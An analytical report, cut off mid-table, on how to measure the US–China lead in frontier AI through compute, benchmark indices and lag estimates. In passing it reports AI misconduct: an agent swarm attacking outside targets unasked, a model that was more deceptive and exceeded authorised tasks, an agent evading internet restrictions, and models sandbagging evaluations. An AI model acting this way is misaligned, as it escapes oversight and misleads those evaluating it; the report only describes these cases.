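# Measuring a Lead in Frontier AI: Deployed Capability, Reserves of Compute and Data, and the Behaviour of Rivals

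## What counts as a lead, and which decisions depend on it

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is an advantage that one developer, state or alliance holds over another in building and using AI systems. Analysts use the word in two senses. A lead in fielded capability means that the systems an actor has in use today are better, or more numerous, than a rival's. A lead in reserves means that it holds more of what is needed to build better systems, chiefly specialised chips, data and electricity. The two usually go together because developers use reserves to gain capability, but they can differ greatly in size, as they do between the United States and China.

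In late 2026 the United States had roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes research and interviews on AI risk, yet the best Chinese models were only about six months behind the best American ones. These figures may both be right, because a ratio of computing power doesn't convert into months at a fixed rate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the advantage in computing power alone should put American developers about 13 months ahead. The Institute attributes the loss of about half that expected lead to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

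### How chips, data and electricity become a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to a user's input. Training is the search for good values of these parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text, measures the error and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced it. In the second stage, post-training, the developer sets narrower tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, and reinforces the attempts that people or automatic checks score well. The developer then tests the model's safety and capabilities. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, said in a 2024 interview that pre-training alone can take months and occupy tens of thousands of chips, according to The Decoder's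 *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

Running a finished model, known as inference, also takes chips for as long as people use the model. A developer therefore has to divide its chips between building the next system and serving the present one. It also has to divide them between the stages of training, and that split has changed quickly. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI-policy institute GovAI, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Post-training took about 5% of their combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%.

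The arithmetic of a training run is simple. The total number of operations is

C = N × r × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, r the rated speed of each, u the fraction of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and t the duration. Take, as an illustration, 10,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days. They perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. A rival with a sixteenth of the chips would need almost four years for the same run. It will more likely accept a smaller run, and the penalty for doing so is milder than the ratio suggests. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, as ChinaTalk points out, so a sixteenth of the compute leaves a developer some steps behind and does not leave it with a model a sixteenth as good.

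Data determines what the model can learn from this computation. Pre-training needs broad data, and Qian argues that American and Chinese developers draw on largely the same public web for it. Post-training needs specialised material that is harder to obtain, such as problems that experts have marked or simulated workplaces in which a model can practise. Electricity powers and cools the chips, so it limits how many an actor can run, but extra power doesn't help an actor that has no more chips to use. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian finds that the supply of advanced chips and memory is the binding constraint on Chinese computing power.

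An assessor also has to distinguish stocks from flows. A stock is what an actor holds at a given moment, such as the chips in its data centres. A flow is what is produced over a period, such as the operations those chips perform in a month, the models a company completes in a year, or the new chips that factories make. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has 16 times as much computing power as China but produces about 50 times as much. Most of the gap between the two ratios exists because Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. If Chinese companies could no longer get American chips in these ways, the ratio of stocks would move towards the ratio of production as older chips dropped out of use.

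### Whose lead, and in what

The figures of 16 and 50 compare different parties. According to ChinaTalk, the ratio of 16 compares the top American laboratories with the Chinese ones and includes computing power that the Chinese side rents abroad. The ratio of 50 compares the output of two countries. Before counting anything, an assessor has to decide whether to measure the lead of a company, a state or a coalition of states.

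Rented chips can be counted by location, by user or by legal control. In 2025, 80,000 Hours reports, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 servers rented there. That computing power counts as Malaysia's by location and China's by user. By legal control it might count as the United States', because the US government could press Malaysia to end the arrangement. None of these counts is wrong, but a government needs the count by user to estimate what China can train next year, and the count by location to estimate what China could still train after a crisis.

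Leads between companies are much smaller than leads between countries. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as quoted in CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model*. An American company can therefore be well ahead of every Chinese competitor but level with another American company. Measuring the lead by coalition makes it look larger. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic writes of "America and its allies" and of a lead that democracies hold in compute. Including allies makes practical sense because ASML, the only company that builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, is Dutch, and the restrictions on selling those machines to China depend on the Dutch government as well as the American one.

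Measuring a lead also requires specifying what the lead is in. In response to Amodei's position, Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the United States should lead in, by how much and for how long, and why model quality should count for more than manufacturing, energy or alliances. Qian finds the same confusion in the Washington debate, where people combine China's engineers, power stations and data with its commercial success and its popular open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) into a general impression that China is winning. She considers most of these irrelevant to frontier capability over the period of a slowdown. Her argument depends heavily on that period being short. Power stations that cannot offset a shortage of chips next year might matter a good deal over ten years, if the shortage eased.

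### Three decisions that turn on the answer

The size of the lead most directly affects how long the leader can slow down without being overtaken. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that developers deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets without being asked to. He also wrote, in lines that Qian quotes, that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, and that if they slow down more, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

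This limit is tight compared with his other figures. Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but he puts the lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On those numbers, democracies acting alone could not gain the time he wants. As remedies, he supports coordinating with China, the last of the three steps in his essay, and extending the lead through curbs on chips, chipmaking equipment, model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

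The limit also depends on an assumption about the follower's pace. Suppose the lead is worth seven months of progress at the normal pace, and the leader halves its pace while the follower keeps up its own. The leader loses half a month of lead every month, so the follower catches up after 14 months. If the follower's pace drops to three-quarters because it has less to copy, the leader loses only a quarter of a month each month and the lead lasts 28 months. These paces are invented for illustration, but ChinaTalk argues that an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too, because they learn from American models, methods and second-hand datasets. The true gap might hardly change if American companies only delayed releasing finished models, but if they gave up computing power, they would lose part of the lead, though probably not all of it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,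 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as TheZvi, also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the worry is that China would go on to push the frontier forward itself. A lag in months measures only how far the follower is from catching up, not its ability to move past the leader.

Companies face the same kind of decision, with other companies as their rivals. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, took effect in February 2026. It commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment as needed if the company has built, or will soon build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The policy ties "highly capable" to the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument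 that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

The policy does not give a number or unit for "significant", and the test is what Anthropic believes. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the situation applies. Comparing released models is not enough to judge the second condition, that nobody else will *soon* have a comparable model. That also requires some knowledge of rivals' chips and unreleased systems, and of how quickly they could turn these into something usable. If American companies are only a few months apart, the condition will rarely be met, and usually only briefly.

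Anthropic ties its restraint to competitors because a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* records another justification, which is that the old policy gave a company a motive not to admit to a dangerous capability, since admitting it would lead to burdensome measures or a pause. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the wording on a significant lead, along with a statement added in April that the company would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. In November 2026, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model and called it "very substantial". Six weeks is between a tenth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, and most of a two-month lead over an American competitor.

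Export policy needs another measurement. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" by which China could close the gap. He was speaking about reserves and the flow into them (Chhabra, 2025). An official deciding on a licence has to estimate how many chips it would add to what Chinese developers could otherwise make, rent or smuggle, and how much capability those chips would yield a year or more later. The present gap between models measures neither, though people often argue as if it did. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model in January 2025, many observers, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, concluded that the controls had failed. Much of that dispute arises because people use different measures. 80,000 Hours,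 for example, looks at chip production and concludes that the controls work where governments enforce them.

### What an assessor would have to find out

The fullest list of these measurements is in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development. They examine a possible American national project to build advanced AI first. They consider this project very dangerous, and an insufficient lead is first on their list of ways it could fail. To measure that lead, they set out the following questions, grouped here by the kind of lead each concerns.

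| Subject | What Barnett and Scher ask | What the answer bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Models | How do Chinese models do in clean comparisons, including on longer tasks that they carry out on their own? How good are Chinese developers' algorithms? | Capability now |
| Computing power | How much can Chinese companies use? Will present differences secure the American lead, and for how long? | Reserves, as a stock |
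| Chip supply | How good are China's best chips, how many can its factories make, and how fast could output grow? How much smuggling is there? | Reserves, as a flow |
| Money, people and data | How much capital do Chinese developers have, how strong are their teams, and how hard is it to obtain good datasets? | Speed of turning reserves into capability |
| Outside help | How likely are Chinese projects to get American models by open release, purchase or hacking? How far do they rely on Western research? | Capability gained without matching reserves |
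| Hidden work | How great is the risk of secret projects? Can an observer detect a training run from the local power grid? | Error in every other estimate |
| Interference | How much are countries already slowing each other down, for instance by cyberattack? | Both kinds of lead |

Outsiders cannot answer many of these questions. Barnett and Scher assign several to governments, which can track data centres and gather intelligence, and one, on how well companies protect their models, to the companies themselves. Even comparing models can mislead when the developer is a rival, because it might make a model underperform on purpose or lock its best abilities behind a password, and no known test establishes the most that a model can do.

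None of the questions under that heading covers how large a lead would be enough. Qian raised this with people in Washington who wanted tighter export controls so that the United States could get further ahead and then have room to slow down. When she asked "How far ahead is far ahead?", nobody seemed to have a clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a bigger lead is always better, and Amodei wants the lead "as large as possible". Qian thinks the problem is partly psychological. People anxious about losing seize on signs of Chinese strength, and mistake stated ambitions for achievements and resources for capabilities. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any regulation of the pace of AI development.

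Her complaint is strong, because nobody can meet a condition that has no threshold. Nobody knows how many months of safety work a slowdown would have to cover, so it is reasonable to want a larger lead, but we can still state what a sufficient lead consists of. It has to cover the progress the leader means to forgo, less whatever the follower loses when the leader slows, plus a margin for error in measuring the lead. That margin is sizeable. ChinaTalk adds two months to a measured gap of about seven, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months.

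Some politicians would reject this exercise. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump, who opposes slowing down, has said that "whoever wins AI wins". On that view, no lead short of final victory is enough. Advocates of the largest possible lead seldom consider that a rival expecting to fall hopelessly behind may have reason to attack before it does.

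## Measuring the gap between released models

An evaluator has to infer a lag in months from test scores, which takes three steps. The evaluator chooses tests that neither side has mastered, scores each side's best released model under the same conditions, and converts the difference in scores into the time the leader took to cover it. The choices at each step can change the estimate by several months. The estimate also leaves out any better models that a company keeps in-house.

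### Choosing and running the tests

A test is no longer useful for measuring the gap between models once all the strong ones get nearly everything right. Evaluators call such a test saturated. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, used several saturated tests alongside harder ones when it compared American models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. These scores, in per cent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

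| Test | Problems public? | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
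| Building attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

The size of the gap between released models depends on the benchmark. GLM-5.2 is ahead of Opus 4.8 in mathematics, which on its own would suggest that there is hardly a gap, but GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench.

Testing models under equal conditions takes some work. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, at the reduced numerical precision that Z.ai seems to use for its own customers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly. When CAISI left out Z.ai's short instruction on how to format answers, the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified also tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. CAISI thinks the likely causes are different instructions,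 different limits on how much text a model may generate, and different scaffolding, the software through which a model opens files and runs commands. An evaluator who compares a Chinese model's score from one organisation with an American model's score from another cannot separate these effects from a difference in capability.

CAISI also tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that can't do it. That is the right way to find out what the models can do, but it means the cyber scores measure something slightly different from what an ordinary customer could use.

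Public tests can also be contaminated, meaning that their problems and answers end up in a model's training data. A developer can also tune a model to the style of a well-known test without showing it the answers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Contamination or tuning would produce this pattern. However, PortBench tests rewriting programs, which is a different skill from repairing them, so this one result can't prove that either occurred. The result is still a good reason to give private tests more weight when they disagree with public ones.

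Faulty tests distort the gap too. Suppose the answer key is wrong for one problem in ten. A model that solves every problem then scores 90%, and a model that solves 70% scores 63%, so a true gap of 30 points looks like 27. The leader's score would also stop rising at 90%, even if the model kept improving, because it would have no valid problems left to solve.

### How one index combines many tests

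A single test also can't track both sides for long, because models may have mastered by 2026 a test on which they would have scored close to zero in 2023. The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this by combining dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Qian, some people in the field regard the ECI as the most reliable single measure of AI progress.

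The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how capable the model is and how hard the benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a the steepness with which scores on that benchmark rise as capability grows. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks and looks for the values of C, D and a that together best reproduce them. A model doesn't need to have taken every test. Two models that share no test can still be compared through other models that took some of the same tests as each of them.

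The same difference in capability can look large or small, depending on the test. With a steepness of 0.2, two models five points apart on the index would score about 38% and 62% on a benchmark whose difficulty lies midway between them, a gap of 24 percentage points. On an easy benchmark, with a difficulty 15 points below the weaker model, they would score 95.3% and 98.2%, a gap of less than three points. The index corrects for this by estimating each test's difficulty along with each model's capability.

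The numbers have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to these two. CAISI fits a similar statistical model, drawn from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time.

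Both methods rank models on a single scale, which hides uneven abilities. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 on the ECI, almost level with Opus 4.8 at 157.7. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. It also did very well on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes on their answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the day after the release that Kimi K3 had beaten every American model in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). In preliminary tests of hacking skill, however, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly below the latest frontier models. An official worried about cyberattacks should use the hacking result rather than the average.

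Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in, so old scores change. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, had 144.6 points in the data behind Epoch's comparison of the United States and China, and has 146.5 in the September 2026 data. That 1.9-point revision equals about a month and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace. On an earlier page, Epoch described a gap of about 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are 3 points apart in the September data. Gaps should therefore be calculated only between scores from the same edition of the data.

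### Two ways to turn points into months

Epoch's September data provide two ways to calculate China's lag behind the United States. The best Chinese model in the data, Kimi K3, scores 157.33 points, and the best American one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, scores 162.48.

The date method measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Epoch takes the best Chinese score on a given day and finds the last day on which the best American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex held the American record from 5 February 2026 with 156.22 points, slightly below Kimi K3. On 5 March OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.55 and put the American side ahead of Kimi K3's level from then on. Kimi K3 came out 133 days later, so the lag on its release date was 4.4 months.

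The score method divides the present gap by the speed at which the frontier moves:

lag = (leader's score − follower's score) / points gained per year.

Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, the 5.15-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 equals 4.4 months of progress.

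The two results match partly by luck. The score method counts GPT-5.4 Pro's 1.2-point lead over Kimi K3, worth about a month, which the date method leaves out. But only the date method counts the 37 days before Kimi K3 came out, when no American model set a new record. These differences happened to cancel here, but they do not on other days.

| Date | Best Chinese model and score | Lag by the date method | Lag by the score method |
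|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba), 153.55 | 7.1 months | 7.7 months |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot), 157.33 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 1 September 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot), 157.33 | 5.9 months | 4.4 months |

One release cut the lag by about three months overnight. The lag under the date method then grew by a day for each day that no Chinese developer did better, while the score method's result did not change because neither side had set a new record. A commentator could have said in mid-July that China was catching up fast and at the end of August that it was falling behind again, with no new American record in between. It is safer to average the lag over a year or so, or at least to state the date it was measured.

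The score method depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, so a rate that mixes the years before and after will be too low now. The average since GPT-4 in March 2023 is about 11 points a year, which would lengthen Kimi K3's lag to 5.5 months. Epoch's rate for models without reasoning, 6 points a year, would lengthen it to more than ten months. Even the recent trend of 14 points a year averages out shorter bursts of progress. Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months and by 8 points on average. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal a lag of nearly seven months.

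Much of that disagreement probably arises because the frontier advanced unusually fast over the winter. It rose by 6.6 points between 11 December 2025 and 23 April 2026, or 18 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take just over five months. If Epoch also treated scores within one point as equal here, as it does when comparing countries, the figure would fall to about four and a half months. The date method uses the actual speed at which the leader gained the most recent points. The score method is steadier and better for forecasting, provided that the recent trend continues.

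Both calculations are less exact than their decimals suggest. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7 points. With the American scores held at their central values, that interval gives a lag of 2.8 to 5.3 months by the date method and 2.4 to 6.6 months by the score method.

### Why the published estimates differ

Until Kimi K3 appeared, American officials and AI executives took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios. The more careful estimates mostly fall in the lower half of that range. CAISI (2026) evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, two months before GLM-5.2 came out. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested open-weight models only on hacking tasks, and Clark (2026) quotes its results in *Import AI 465*. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*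 cited a newer Epoch estimate and added its own projection.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models on the ECI, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026), mixed tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026), mixed tests | Level with GPT-5.2, about 6 months older |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking only | Level with Opus 4.6, about 4 months older |
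| AISI, quoted by Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch, cited by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Projection for Chinese models in general | Up to 9 months |

The maximum of 14 months in Epoch's series dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch averages the gap over every day since 2023, so the average describes the whole period better than it describes the present.

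CAISI found an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the longest of the measured lags from 2026. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency may have a political agenda. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then less than three months old. CAISI placed it nearer to GPT-5, from August 2025, because it did much worse in abstract reasoning, hacking and software development than in mathematics. Epoch's data support that placement, since DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2 on the ECI, just under GPT-5's 150.

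The length of the lag then depends on which American model it is measured from. Measured from GPT-5, the first to reach DeepSeek's score, the lag is 8.5 months. If scores within one point count as equal, the starting point moves two months later, to GPT-5 Pro, and the lag is 6.5 months. The lag also depends on the choice of Chinese model. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model so far, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scores nearly two points higher on the ECI.

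The Decoder points out that CAISI's April report showed the gap widening, while an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis showed it as roughly constant. CAISI's next assessment put GLM-5.2 about six months behind, which doesn't fit a steadily widening gap. The gap in hacking has narrowed. AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and at 4 to 7 months in its latest analysis. That analysis used 70 narrow tasks, and the gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack.

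The two scoring methods can also produce different estimates of Chinese progress. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI called it a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. In Epoch's data from that winter, it scored 6.5 points higher than V3.1, equivalent to more than five months of frontier progress. CAISI used fewer tests and gave hacking more weight, so it measured a different mix of skills.

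The claim at the other extreme is that the lag has shrunk to almost nothing. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. At its release Kimi K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Artificial Analysis's ranking, which were five weeks and one week old. But Kimi K3's lag runs from the time when an American developer first reached its level, which OpenAI did in March on the ECI, not from the release of the models that beat it. Measuring from the *newest* American model of equal strength causes the same error. It would give a lag of only seven weeks, the age of Opus 4.8 when Kimi K3 drew level with it.

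### Scores that do not convert into months

Scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index are easy to misread when the index changes. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported August 2026 scores of 60 for both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 and 63 for Claude Opus 5. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the best Chinese model, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Comparing these scores directly suggests that the American lead grew from 3 points to 18 in three months.

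Most of that growth can't be taken at face value. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13 points less than Kimi K3 had in August, and Moonshot's newer model is very unlikely to have been that much worse. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added, one of which measures how often a model makes things up. Even a single model's score can change, as when GLM-5.2 went from 51 points in early July, according to The Next Web (2026), to 53 by the August comparison.

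American developers had also released better models. Kimi K3 fell from third in the ranking in July to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Measuring how much the lead grew would require scoring the August and November models on the same version of the index. The 18-point gap on the November version may well be large, but we can't convert it into months without knowing how fast the leader's score has been rising on that version.

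The nine-month gap in Tom's Hardware's headline is a projection. The article starts from a September estimate by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It then assumes that tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation will slow Chinese developers down. No pair of models in the article is nine months apart. The gap could grow to nine months, but the best measured figure in the article is Epoch's six to seven months.

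Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points. That is compatible with a lag of six months, because the figure measures a difference in score and not the time the leader took to cover it. Kimi K3 scores only 3.2% below Claude Fable 5 on the ECI but is more than four months behind. Percentage gaps also depend on where the scale begins. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap would become 8%, while the lag in months stayed the same. On a nearly saturated test, as in the example of the two models five points apart, a real difference in capability may show up as less than three percentage points. To convert Stanford's figure into months, an assessor needs the leader's rate of progress on the same measure. If the top score had been rising by 5.4 points a year, 2.7 points would equal six months.

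### Leads between companies

In the same data, 17 models set a new record on the ECI from February 2024 to June 2026. Nine of them took the lead from another company, and the other eight were OpenAI models that beat OpenAI's own record.

OpenAI held the top score for about 80% of that time. Anthropic and Google each overtook it twice before June 2026, and OpenAI regained the lead after 16 to 84 days. Its own spells in the lead lasted about six to seven months in three cases out of four. Anthropic took the lead again with Claude Fable 5 in June and still held it at the end of Epoch's data. Two of the nine changes of leader were too close to call by Epoch's own standard because the new leader was less than one point ahead. One of these was the change in June, when Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points.

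The distances behind the two leaders are larger. At the end of Epoch's data in August 2026, the score method gives these lags behind Claude Fable 5:

| Company | Best model and score | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.71 | 0.7 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 157.33 | 4.4 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 157.12 | 4.6 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max, 156.42 | 5.2 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6, 156.15 | 5.4 months |
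| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, 155.16 | 6.3 months |

On this measure, the American lead over China was the lead of two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The best Chinese model was level with Google's and slightly ahead of xAI's and Meta's, although these differences are well within the margin of error. Google's position may also reflect its release schedule more than its ability, because its model here was a Flash, one of its smaller and faster models, and it had not released a larger one since February. Amodei's remark that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart fits Anthropic and OpenAI well, but the others only loosely.

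These figures also matter for Anthropic's promise to delay a model if the company has a significant lead over every competitor. An advantage of 0.8 points corresponds to a lead of about three weeks, and the 90% intervals of the two leading models overlap almost completely. Anthropic could use such evidence to show that it was well ahead of Meta or xAI, but not that it was ahead of OpenAI.

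## From the best model to capability in use

The scores of released models measure what each side's customers can buy or download. Capability in use also depends on the models that developers keep back, on how many people and firms use AI, and on whether armed forces can use it in operations. Unreleased models probably lengthen the American lead over China. Adoption figures favour the United States on some measures and China on others, and slow military procurement could cancel the lead.

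### Models that exist but are not on general release

The best model a developer has trained, the best one its own staff use and the best one it sells can be three different systems. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. The model had also improved in some ways, but customers did not get those improvements. For example, it was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

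OpenAI's staff couldn't freely use its newest systems either. NDTV Profit reports that the company paused training and tool use for its top models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. During such a pause, a model can still answer questions, but it can't run code or experiments, and that work is much of its value inside the company.

A developer can also restrict only some of a model's abilities. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests. An assessor therefore has to rate its hacking ability twice, once for ordinary customers and once for the testers. Anthropic restricted a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected users. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with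 a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at about 12. A ranking of models on general sale would not have shown that advance.

The correction for unreleased models is simple in principle:

lag between trained models = lag between released models + a − b,

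where a is the time the leader keeps a new model to itself before release and b is the time the follower does. ChinaTalk's estimate that American secrecy adds two months to a measured gap of about seven gives nine months, but only if Chinese developers release their models at once. If they wait a month, the true lag is eight months, and if they also wait two, it is seven. For a shelved model, a has no fixed value. It keeps growing until the company releases something equally capable.

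Outsiders don't know b. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, that China operates models that are not publicly available, so the actual gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Some indirect evidence counts against a large hidden Chinese lead. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Zhipu (Z.ai) thought the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful and thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years.

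These men presumably know their own companies' unreleased models. They might have reasons to sound modest, and they might not know about a model built for the armed forces. But they blamed the gap largely on a shortage of computing power, and a secret project would need the same scarce chips.

Chinese developers have also had good commercial reasons to publish. Observers have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would force a more closed approach, but developers have kept releasing open models (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that Baidu began to publish some flagship models after first keeping them closed. This suggests that b has been short so far.

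The measured lag may not stay short. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, though they have announced no final policy. Such a restriction would lengthen the lag without making any Chinese model worse. A chip shortage could also lengthen it, but that would reflect a real loss of capability. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhipu has delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips. An assessor who only watches release dates can't tell whether a restriction or a shortage caused the delay.

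### Who uses the models

Many American commentators believe that the United States builds the best models while China is better at putting AI to use. The evidence that China is better at using AI is mixed. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, collects three surveys that disagree about which country is ahead. These are the first three rows of this table. The last two rows are Microsoft's later figures, reported in Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, and a count by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), reported in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

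| Survey or estimate | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
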